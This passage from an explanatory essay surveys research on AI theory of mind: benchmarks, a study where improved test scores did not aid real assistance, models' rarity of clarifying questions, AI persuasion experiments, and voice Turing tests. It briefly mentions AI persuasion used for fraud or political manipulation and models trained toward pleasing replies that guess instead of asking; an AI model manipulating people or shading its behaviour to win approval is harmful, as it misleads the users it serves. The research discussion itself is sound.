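The tasks show that a current model can take into account what others know when it plans. But the characters obey every instruction and never question being repeatedly sent out of the room. They also have no goals of their own, so the model only has to track what they have seen. *EnactToM* (2026) is a benchmark for functional theory of mind in embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space.

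### Do better scores lead to better help?

If theory of mind matters in conversation, improving it should make an assistant more useful. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1 in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* They used two kinds of prompt, one of which asks the model to take the other person's perspective, and two kinds of further training. All four methods had raised scores on written tests of theory of mind.

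None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement when the models helped simulated users with mathematics, physics, code or documents. On one set of school and university questions, GPT-4o's score rose from 83.2 to at most 83.4 percent, while every modified version of Llama did slightly worse than the original. The methods helped in conversations about mental health, but the largest gain in the overall rating was 0.21 points, on ratings of about 7.5. Two of the methods also lowered Llama's ratings for safety and ethics. When 100 people ranked anonymous replies from the different versions, the improvements were often too small for them to notice.

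One explanation is that the written tests measure something that matters little in real conversations. Another is that the methods raised the models' test scores without improving the underlying skill. A third is that how well an assistant models the user rarely limits how well it can solve a physics problem, so even a real improvement would have little effect. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and both models are now obsolete.

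### Reaching a shared understanding

In conversation, people don't have to guess everything. If a friend says "Let's meet at the usual place" and you know two usual places, you ask which one. Linguists call this "grounding", which means making sure both sides understand the same thing. It includes asking for clarification, confirming what someone meant and checking that an answer was useful.

In 2025, Omar Shaikh and researchers at Microsoft compared grounding, the process of reaching a shared understanding, in real conversations between people and between people and language models, including some from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The models were a third as likely as people to start a clarification and a sixteenth as likely to follow up by asking for more information. Early grounding failures also predicted trouble later in the conversation.

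Never asking for clarification is a weakness, because the system has to infer what the person could have told it. But this may have more to do with training than with ability. Developers reward models for replies that people like, and someone comparing two replies may prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question. A model might recognise that a request is ambiguous and still guess, which would be another case of a model not acting on what it knows. Developers can probably correct this more easily than an inability to recognise ambiguity, although people would find a model that asks about everything just as tiresome.

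### Do only outcomes matter?

One could reply that these doubts about method don't matter. Deep Blue's victory still counted even though it won by searching through moves, and a donation is worth the same to Save the Children however the AI obtained it. For anyone worried about fraud or political manipulation, what a machine can get people to do matters more than whether it understands them.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that a machine without human understanding can't hold a convincing conversation or change someone's mind. But it applies only to measured outcomes, nearly all from short typed exchanges between strangers. A persuader who misjudges a stranger loses only that conversation and doesn't have to work with them the next day, as they would with a colleague. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the listener already knows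 and trusts. However, part of a friend's advantage would come from that trust, which a machine could lack even if it understood the listener just as well.

The persuasion experiments also had only one listener at a time, so the AI never had to choose an argument that would win over one member of a committee without offending another. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) criticises the classical Turing test for covering only a small part of natural conversation, and proposes a version with several people and several AIs.

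Machines have done much worse at passing for human when they have to speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges thought the best of 11 speech systems was human 38 percent of the time in English, compared with 87 percent for real speakers. In Chinese, the figures were 37 and 70 percent. A voice can sound artificial even if the system understands the listener perfectly, so these results don't measure social modelling either. The systems included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have replaced.

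Physical presence can also add less than people expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which attentive, non-judgemental listening over video didn't make people more persuasive. But those results concern persuasion, where supplying facts helps a lot. Seeing the other person's face is more useful to someone deciding whether to tell a frightened patient the rest of the diagnosis today.
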